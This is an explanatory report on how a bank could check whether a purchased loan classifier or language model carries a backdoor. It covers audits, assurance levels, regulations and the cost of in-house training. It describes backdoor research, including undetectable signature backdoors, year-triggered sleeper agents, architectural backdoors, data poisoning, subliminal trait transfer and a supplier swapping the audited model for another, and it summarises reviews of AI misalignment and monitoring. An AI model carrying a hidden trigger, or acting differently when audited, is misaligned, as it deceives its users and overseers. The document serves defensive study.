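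The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others find out whether a company may have used their work. It does little for a recipient who worries about backdoors. A poisoned page on a small website would probably fall outside the top 10 percent, and the summary gives only the names of the domains it lists. The template doesn't require hashes, so nobody can check the summary against the weights. The rule doesn't apply to Snoogle's loan classifier because it isn't a general-purpose model. A separate part of the Act sets quality standards for training data in credit scoring but doesn't require companies to publish the data.

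California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a similar high-level description of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and whether they used synthetic data. It doesn't require hashes either.

A publisher could add a Merkle root to either document with very little effort, since it is only 32 bytes long. A root published with the finished model comes too late to rule out a forged dataset, but it would stop the publisher from changing the dataset before showing it to an auditor.

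## What outside audits and regulators can certify

Few recipients have the staff to read a training program, check a Merkle tree and replay a training run. The bank would more likely hire an auditor to do this, or rely on one that Snoogle has hired. The auditor can honestly sign a statement that it found no backdoor, but not that the model has none.

### What an auditor can sign

An auditor that can only query the classifier can make statistical statements about ordinary applications. Suppose it looks for approvals that any loan officer would refuse, runs 3,000 randomly chosen applications, and finds none. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary applications had this problem, the chance of missing it every time would be

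0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor can sign, with 95 percent confidence, that the problem affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. This statement doesn't cover applications that a key holder has prepared. On hidden behavior, the most the auditor can sign is that it tried certain inputs and saw nothing wrong.

Even that assumes Snoogle didn't recognize the auditor's queries and answer them with a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends test environments where the audited company can neither watch nor influence the tests.

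An auditor that has the weights can hash the file to tie its statement to one particular model. It can look for components that a loan classifier doesn't need, run backdoor detectors and try fine-tuning. Detector results are worth certifying only with their error rates, preferably measured against trainers who knew how the detector worked. For some networks, the auditor can also certify robustness, but only to small changes in a single loan application.

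An auditor who also has the data and logs can replay the whole training run and sign a statement that the declared program, data and random numbers produce exactly this file, though any of the three could still be the source of a backdoor. If the auditor replayed only a sample of the segments, the statement has to include how many.

An auditor who is present before and during training can verify some facts that nobody can reconstruct afterward. The auditor can contribute to the random seed after Snoogle has committed to the data, count how many models Snoogle trained before choosing one, and record data that arrive during the run. The auditor can then certify that Snoogle didn't choose the random numbers or pick a convenient model from many.

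| Claim | Least access needed | Strongest statement an auditor could sign | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Queries | "On a random sample of this size, the error rate was in this range." | Inputs unlike the sample |
| Absence of known triggers | Queries | "No trigger on this list changed the decision on the applications we tried." | Triggers missing from the list, including those that differ for every input |
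| File identity | Weights | "The file we examined has this hash." | What the file does, and whether the trainer's service runs it |
| Data used | Data and logs | "Training used these committed records and no others." | Whether the records are clean |
| Procedure followed | Data and logs, plus observation if the trainer could have chosen the seed | "This program, run on these data with this seed, produces exactly this file." | Whether the program contains a backdoor |
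| Absence of any backdoor | No level is enough | "We found no backdoor using these methods." | Backdoors that these methods can't find |

The statements about data and procedure require a full replay or a proof that covers the whole run.

The bank can get closest to the last claim by writing the training program and supplying the data. If an auditor then helps draw the random seed and reruns every training step on trustworthy machines, the auditor can certify that Snoogle had no opportunity to plant a backdoor. That would settle the bank's doubts about Snoogle, but records from the bank's own applicants could still be poisoned.

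#### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 1 trainer in 100 plants a backdoor. Half of these trainers do it carelessly, and an audit of the finished model catches 80 percent of their backdoors. The other half plant undetectable ones. The audit also wrongly fails 5 percent of models without backdoors, and because it can't distinguish these from models with undetectable backdoors, it fails about 5 percent of those too.

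Out of 10,000 trainers, 9,405 honest ones pass, along with 10 careless cheats and about 48 careful ones. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any audit that examines only the finished model. Such an audit catches most of the careless cheats, so the backdoors that remain are mostly ones it can't find.

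### The case for more than queries

In 2024, outside audits of leading AI models relied mainly on querying them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors should have the weights as well, which would allow stronger attacks, closer study of the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and results of the company's own tests, so that auditors could examine the development process and design better-targeted tests.

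For planted backdoors, outside-the-box access is the more valuable of the two, because the weights alone can't expose a white-box undetectable one.

Companies object that this access could leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. They suggest similar arrangements, such as having auditors work on company premises with monitored computers. Protected hardware can also hide the auditor's tests from the company and the company's weights from the auditor. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

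### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries, plus some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
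| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to internals, samples of training logs, some training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Years of access to all weights, training data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
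| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, attested hardware, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | That nobody is using an unknown evasion technique or has broken well-studied cryptography |

They recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. These audits can find mistakes, sloppy testing and gaps between policy and practice, but they are much less likely to find fraud. The bank's main worry is a backdoor planted by the trainer, which is a deliberate deception, and the two levels that companies could realistically buy soon rest on the assumption that no such deception is taking place.

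Level 3 would catch most concealment. One sample conclusion at this level is that an accounting of all computing power shows no secret training runs above an agreed size. This would be good evidence against a hidden large model, but a trainer can plant a backdoor with a few poisoned documents inside a declared run. A level 3 auditor would also have the training data and detailed logs, but would need to replay or prove the right training steps to notice a small change.

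Level 4 is meant to catch even small hidden runs by a company that cheats whenever it can. It includes destroying hardware samples to look for tampering and using several audit teams that share no tools, which would help against the corrupted-tool problem in software builds. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 was very difficult at best and that level 4 was infeasible but might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

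#### Whether the audited model is the one in use

At level 2, auditors are also supposed to confirm that the company deploys the model they examined, partly by using statistical fingerprints of the model's behavior. These fingerprints can reveal a switch to a cheaper model. But if Snoogle shows the auditor a clean classifier and then serves the bank the same classifier with a signature check added, no efficient fingerprint based on the model's answers will detect the change, because the signature backdoor is black-box undetectable. To rule this out, the bank would have to run the audited file on its own machines or get an attestation that Snoogle's machines are running it.

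Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse automatically when the company changes something important. For the bank, any change to the weights should count as important, since one short round of fine-tuning on poisoned data can add a backdoor to a model that had none.

### METR's audits of Anthropic

The most detailed public examples come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that catastrophic risks from its models are low.

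Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In two claims related to backdoors, Anthropic says that unknown misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is unlikely to cause much harm, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It argues for the second claim in less than a page of a section more than 60 pages long. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

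In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

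The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than the reviewers did. Outside readers can learn of such a gap only if a reviewer is allowed to mention it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

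A model with limited abilities can do only limited damage when it acts on its own, but that wouldn't help the bank, because a backdoor relies on the abilities of the person with the key. Snoogle's classifier can only answer "approve" or "deny", and someone with the key could use those answers to commit fraud.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had also shared non-public material, and METR found that the summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Access to records makes errors like this easy to find, but this one was accidental and nobody had tried to hide it.

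#### Deeper access, less to publish

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic reasons that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so outsiders should see it and publish their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a drawback of this arrangement. Readers know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted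 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

These reviews differ from the audit the bank needs. The October reviewers could judge whether a written argument was sound, but a document can't reveal a backdoor that its authors don't know about or have chosen not to mention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes, so it too was about what the models might do on their own.

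### What the rules require

#### The US accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments without dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

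The accord is mainly about controls. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would help contain an AI agent that breaks into computers it shouldn't touch, but it wouldn't help a recipient whose model gives a chosen answer when its input contains a trigger.

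None of the dated commitments mentions training records, so an auditor's access to them will depend on its contract with the company. Each company also writes the internal standards for its own controls, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with weak standards. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", which is looser because an evaluator might only test a finished model.

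#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest general-purpose rules on models it classes as posing systemic risk, which in practice means the largest ones. Their developers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test how these models behave, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

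The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that describes the training process, the main design choices, and where the data came from and how they selected it. They must give this documentation to regulators on request. If it isn't enough, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. But the required documentation doesn't include checkpoints, random seeds or hashes of the data, so a regulator with the complete file still couldn't replay the training run.

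Snoogle's classifier falls under separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover credit scoring and take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules let regulators see the training data and, in some circumstances, the source code. But the maker of a credit-scoring tool assesses its own compliance before selling it, without an outside body. So the bank would get a declaration signed by Snoogle, the company it is worried about.

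#### State and city laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The current law covers documents, summaries of risk assessments and reports of safety incidents, but doesn't give outsiders access to training records. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and penalizes certain false statements. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

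New York City requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion to have had an outside auditor check it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which requires the tool's results but not its weights or training data. A tool that also favored anyone who put a secret string in their résumé would get the same score, unless many candidates had already used the string.

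### Deterrence and false assurance

An audit that can't detect a backdoor in a model may still identify who planted it. The theorems concern tests of a finished model, so an engineer could still tell an interviewer about a strange late change to the training program, or an investigator could notice that a "profile-cleaning" service has ties to Snoogle. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level, whistleblower rewards. These are among the few checks that work equally well against detectable and undetectable backdoors, but they fail if one employee acted alone and stays quiet.

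Even a modest chance of exposure can deter a company from planting a backdoor. Suppose Snoogle expects to earn $1 million from one, and an audit of its staff and records has a 10 percent chance of exposing the scheme. If Snoogle would lose those earnings when caught, any penalty above $9 million would make the plan unprofitable on average. Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the audit, so the bank's contract should specify what happens if Snoogle has lied.

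Signed statements also make it easier to assign blame. If Snoogle has declared that it used no data beyond the committed records, and a later replay shows otherwise, the bank only has to prove that the declaration was false, not that Snoogle intended to plant a backdoor. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This discourages companies from withholding logs that would expose them.

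Critics worry that audits will reassure people more than they should. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

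The objection that auditors lack authority is hard to answer. A bank supervisor can impose penalties, while METR can only publish, and in October it could publish only because Anthropic didn't use its veto. METR's published reviews show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but if a company can block reviews, the ones the public sees may be skewed in the company's favor. Requiring auditors to disclose any veto or redaction, as METR could with the November redactions, removes part of this problem.

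Payment creates a similar difficulty. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, because an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. They call for new payment methods and, at their third level, require someone other than the audited company to pay. The bank could easily meet this requirement by choosing and paying the auditor itself. People who download a model can't do this unless they pool their money or a regulator acts for them.

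In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra thinks outside groups can play a valuable role, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

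Her criticism applies much less to most of the claims in the table of signed statements. There is a definite answer to whether a file has a certain hash, whether a record belongs to a committed dataset, and whether a replayed step matches, and a second auditor can check the first one's work. An audit limited to such claims would be narrower than the reviews of catastrophic risk, but the bank could hold both Snoogle and the auditor accountable for every claim in it.

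## Training the model in-house

The bank could also train the classifier itself instead of relying on Snoogle. Its own staff would write the training program, choose the records and generate the random seed. Replays, proofs and attestations can show that a trainer followed a program, but they largely don't establish whether the program, the data and the seed are trustworthy. An organization that trains its own model controls all three. The cost depends mostly on the size of the model.

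### What training costs

Few organizations could afford to train a leading model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 processors and cost about $490 million, though xAI's public statements are vague and the true figure could be quite different. Newer models have probably cost more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes much more than training.

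Universities, governments and mid-sized companies can train smaller models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from Swiss public institutions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents a model that its makers call "sovereign", and *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives the cost of small research models. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the smallest models in this group, classifiers that sort shop products by name. Costs are only roughly comparable across these projects because the processors differ.

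| Model | Computing for training | Cost at 2 dollars or euros per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | About 6 million GPU-hours | $12 million |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 56 days on 1,024 GPUs | $2.75 million |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 GPU-hours | €500,000 |
| Research model, 2.7 billion parameters | 2,200 GPU-hours | $4,400 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort products | 94 seconds on one GPU | About 5 cents |
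| Product classifier that counts short strings of letters | 0.06 seconds on one processor thread | Almost nothing |

The cheapest model in the table was also the more accurate of the two product classifiers, and its file is 38 kilobytes. Small models are also cheap to run. In a test on encyclopedia entries, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) put the cost of a million requests at $7 to $11 for small fine-tuned models and $463 to $2,702 for large commercial ones. The large models were no more accurate than the best small model.

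For the language models, these figures leave out most of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs for released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A newcomer can copy a published recipe and skip many of the experiments, but Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to show how much this saves.

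Staff are the other large expense. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs and hardware 47 to 67 percent. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. If those 30 people each cost $300,000 a year, one year of their work would cost $9 million, more than three times as much as the computing.

### What the bank might give up

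Computing costs hardly matter for a loan classifier, so the bank's main question is whether it would lose accuracy by doing without outside models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Two recent pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. A bank can use either one without training anything. It gives the model its past loans along with the new applications, and the model predicts who will default. But the weights still come from somebody else and could contain a backdoor.

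The pretrained models had the largest advantage when records were few or defaults were rare. A bank with many records would probably lose less by using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and has long been among the strongest methods for such data.

The bank could also use logistic regression, which lenders and regulators still treat as a reference. With a suitable penalty on large weights, this method has a single best set of weights for any dataset. Two employees working separately with different software should therefore get the same weights, apart from rounding. Comparing their results gives the bank a check, much like diverse double-compiling, that neural networks don't allow.

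### Four ways to get the same model

For a larger model, the comparison is closer. Suppose an organization wants a language model whose final training run costs $2.75 million, like that of Olmo 3. Exact replay requires slower arithmetic. Based on the tests of Srivastava and colleagues, this example assumes that the run takes the trainer 1.3 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.5 times. Their models were much smaller, and the following figures are invented:

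- The supplier charges $2 million for its staff and experiments, which it spreads over several clients.
- An in-house team consists of ten specialists who cost $3 million for a year, and its trial runs cost as much as the final run.

| Option | Total cost | Chance of catching one tampered segment in 1,000 | How the trainer could still plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced, unchecked | $4.75 million | None | At any point |
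| Outsourced, with 20 segments replayed | $5.7 million | 2% | In the other 980 segments, or through the program, data or seed |
| Outsourced, with a second party replaying everything | $9.7 million | Nearly 100% | Through the program, data or seed |
| In-house | $8.5 million | None, unless somebody replays the run | Only with the help of the organization's own staff |

In this example, training in-house is cheaper than a full replay and leaves a supplier nothing to tamper with. It would become the more expensive option if the in-house team cost another $1.2 million, which could easily happen on a first attempt. An organization that also wanted protection against tampering by its own employees could have a second party replay the in-house run, for a total of about $13.5 million.

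Repeating the loan classifier's full training run would cost almost nothing. If the bank wrote the program, supplied the records and controlled the seed, it could rent the computing from Snoogle, repeat the run itself and be about as safe as if it had never hired Snoogle.

### What the organization still has to trust

Many in-house projects begin with someone else's model, as did most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed. Kurita and colleagues altered pretrained models so that backdoors appeared after the recipient had fine-tuned them, and Choudhary and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors can survive fine-tuning too. Starting from random weights avoids the problem, but for a language model it means paying for the whole training run.

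Public data may contain poisoned documents, and even a well-known dataset can change after its makers have checked it. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that anyone could buy the expired domains on these lists and put up different images. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets. If the makers publish a hash of each original image, users can reject the replacements.

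Software libraries come from hundreds of people the organization has never met. In late December 2022, some people who installed a preview version of PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, also received a malicious package with the same name as one of its real components. The package collected files such as login keys and sent them to a stranger. It did not tamper with models, but someone with a training cluster's login keys could.

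Building everything from source code doesn't remove all the risk. A bank that compiled its training software on a system like the one Malka and colleagues corrupted would get infected programs from clean source code. Their implant stayed inactive during builds so that tests would pass. But an attack like this is much harder than uploading a malicious package.

In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be built into the code that defines a network's layout, as a path that carries a trigger from the input to the output without relying on trained weights. Such a backdoor survives complete retraining from new random weights on clean data, so a bank that copied such a layout from a public website would still have the backdoor after training the model itself. In a 2024 study by Langford and colleagues, developers recognized suspicious components in model code as backdoors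 only 37 percent of the time. A bank can reduce this risk by using a plain, standard layout and asking for a reason for every extra part.

Training on rented machines also requires trusting the cloud company, its other customers and the chip maker. In 2025, Lin and colleagues showed that a program on one type of NVIDIA graphics processor could flip bits in another program's memory on the same chip, lowering the accuracy of some image classifiers by as much as 80 percentage points. The attack requires a shared processor with error correction switched off. It showed that another customer could ruin a model, which the owner would notice, but it did not show that a customer could plant a working backdoor. Buying the machines removes the risk from other customers, but the owner must still trust the chip maker.

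When an organization trains its own model, its employees can do anything the supplier could have done. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It said that its commercial models were unaffected. To guard against this, an organization can require two people to approve each change to the training program and have someone outside the team contribute to the seed. The bank's customers and regulators still have no more reason to take its word about a model it trained than the bank had to take Snoogle's.

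### Data written by another model

Many teams now train on text that another model wrote. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small language models trained on entirely synthetic text. Producing the final collection took 6,145 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour. The helper models used to produce it learned from examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model. A team that used this collection could reproduce its own training exactly and still know little about where the text's content came from.

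Reading training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it named owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. In other experiments, models also picked up harmful tendencies from number lists.

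The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights, or very similar ones. Suppose a small change Δ_T to those weights gave the "teacher" model its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, for some unrelated input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T. A "student" with the same starting weights that learns to copy those outputs changes its own weights by Δ_S, where

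Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T  and so  ⟨Δ_S, Δ_T⟩ ∝ ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about, and they usually move somewhat closer. If the two models start from different weights, the same weight has a different function in each, and copying the teacher's outputs no longer moves the student in the teacher's direction. In the experiments, the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights.

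A model can pass a trait to another model trained on its text, even when the text's meaning doesn't carry the trait. This transfer should be weak if an in-house team trains from its own random weights on text from someone else's model. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on text written by another version of the same model is much more exposed. Starting from random weights doesn't protect against text whose meaning carries the trait, and no cleaning method reliably fixed the poisoned text that Draganov and colleagues built.

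### Training code written by AI agents

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* noted in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A small in-house team has even more reason to use them, because agents can replace some of the specialists it can't afford to hire.

A team that uses an AI agent to write its training code is relying on a model that another company trained. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a sleeper agent that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The cosine-network backdoor requires changing only the few lines that draw the starting weights, which a tired reviewer could miss among thousands of new lines.

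An agent can also do damage by accident. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that models sometimes recommended software packages that didn't exist, and an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names. Those models are now well out of date, but a team should still install packages only from a list that a person has approved.

Code is at least easier to check than weights because people can read it. The training program for a loan classifier may be only a few hundred lines long, so a person can reasonably read all of it. A second agent from a different company can also review it. The team can test the part that draws random numbers by running it with a known seed and comparing the output with that of an independent program.

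### Who trains their own models, and what they publish

Public and nonprofit projects have disclosed the most about how they trained their models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the training and data-processing code, the training logs and the exact text used in each stage. They say that Apertus and Stanford University's Marin also publish their data. This is much more than was published with the notable open releases that Mozilla examined.

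These projects still depend on others. Olmo 3 uses a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, derived from one OpenAI made, and its later training stages include synthetic examples. Replaying the final run would also not test some of the team's choices. The team merged the results of two parallel runs at one stage and compared four settings at another, so a complete audit would have to cover the versions it rejected.

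Training a model can also bring legal duties. *EngGPT2* says that its model counts as a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, so its makers have to publish the summary of training data that they would expect from the supplier if they had downloaded a model instead.

An organization that can't afford its own training run could start from one of these models instead of one with an unknown history. It would still have to trust the project or pay to have the training replayed, but anyone can search the published data, and a poisoned document found years later would be evidence of tampering.

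### Whether a careful supplier is safer

A company training its first model may well be worse at security than a supplier that has trained hundreds. The supplier can employ people who check every package and watch the machines, while a new team is more likely to copy code from a tutorial and install whatever it asks for. Training in-house lowers the risk of a backdoor only if

d + s > b

where d is the chance that the supplier is dishonest, s is the chance that an outsider or a rogue employee tampers with the supplier's work, and b is the chance that one of them tampers with the organization's own. If a careful supplier has an s of 0.1 percent and a new team has a b of 2 percent, outsourcing is safer unless the chance of a dishonest supplier is above 1.9 percent. Nobody has good figures for any of these chances, and undetectable backdoors make d especially hard to estimate from past experience.

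A 1 percent chance that Snoogle is dishonest should worry the bank more than a 1 percent chance of a malicious package. Someone who slips such a package into a popular library reaches thousands of organizations and usually wants passwords or free computing, while Snoogle knows which bank will use its classifier and could sell approvals to that bank's customers.

The bank can also reduce b by using fewer packages, checking their hashes, building its tools reproducibly and asking a second team to repeat the run. These steps are easy for a loan classifier, which one or two competent employees could train on an ordinary computer, and the bank should probably train it that way. For a language model with dozens of contributors and a rented cluster, a new team would struggle to get b below the risk of using a good supplier. The bank could instead keep control of the program, the data and the seed,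 hire the supplier only for computing, and use the money it saves on staff to have a second party replay the run.
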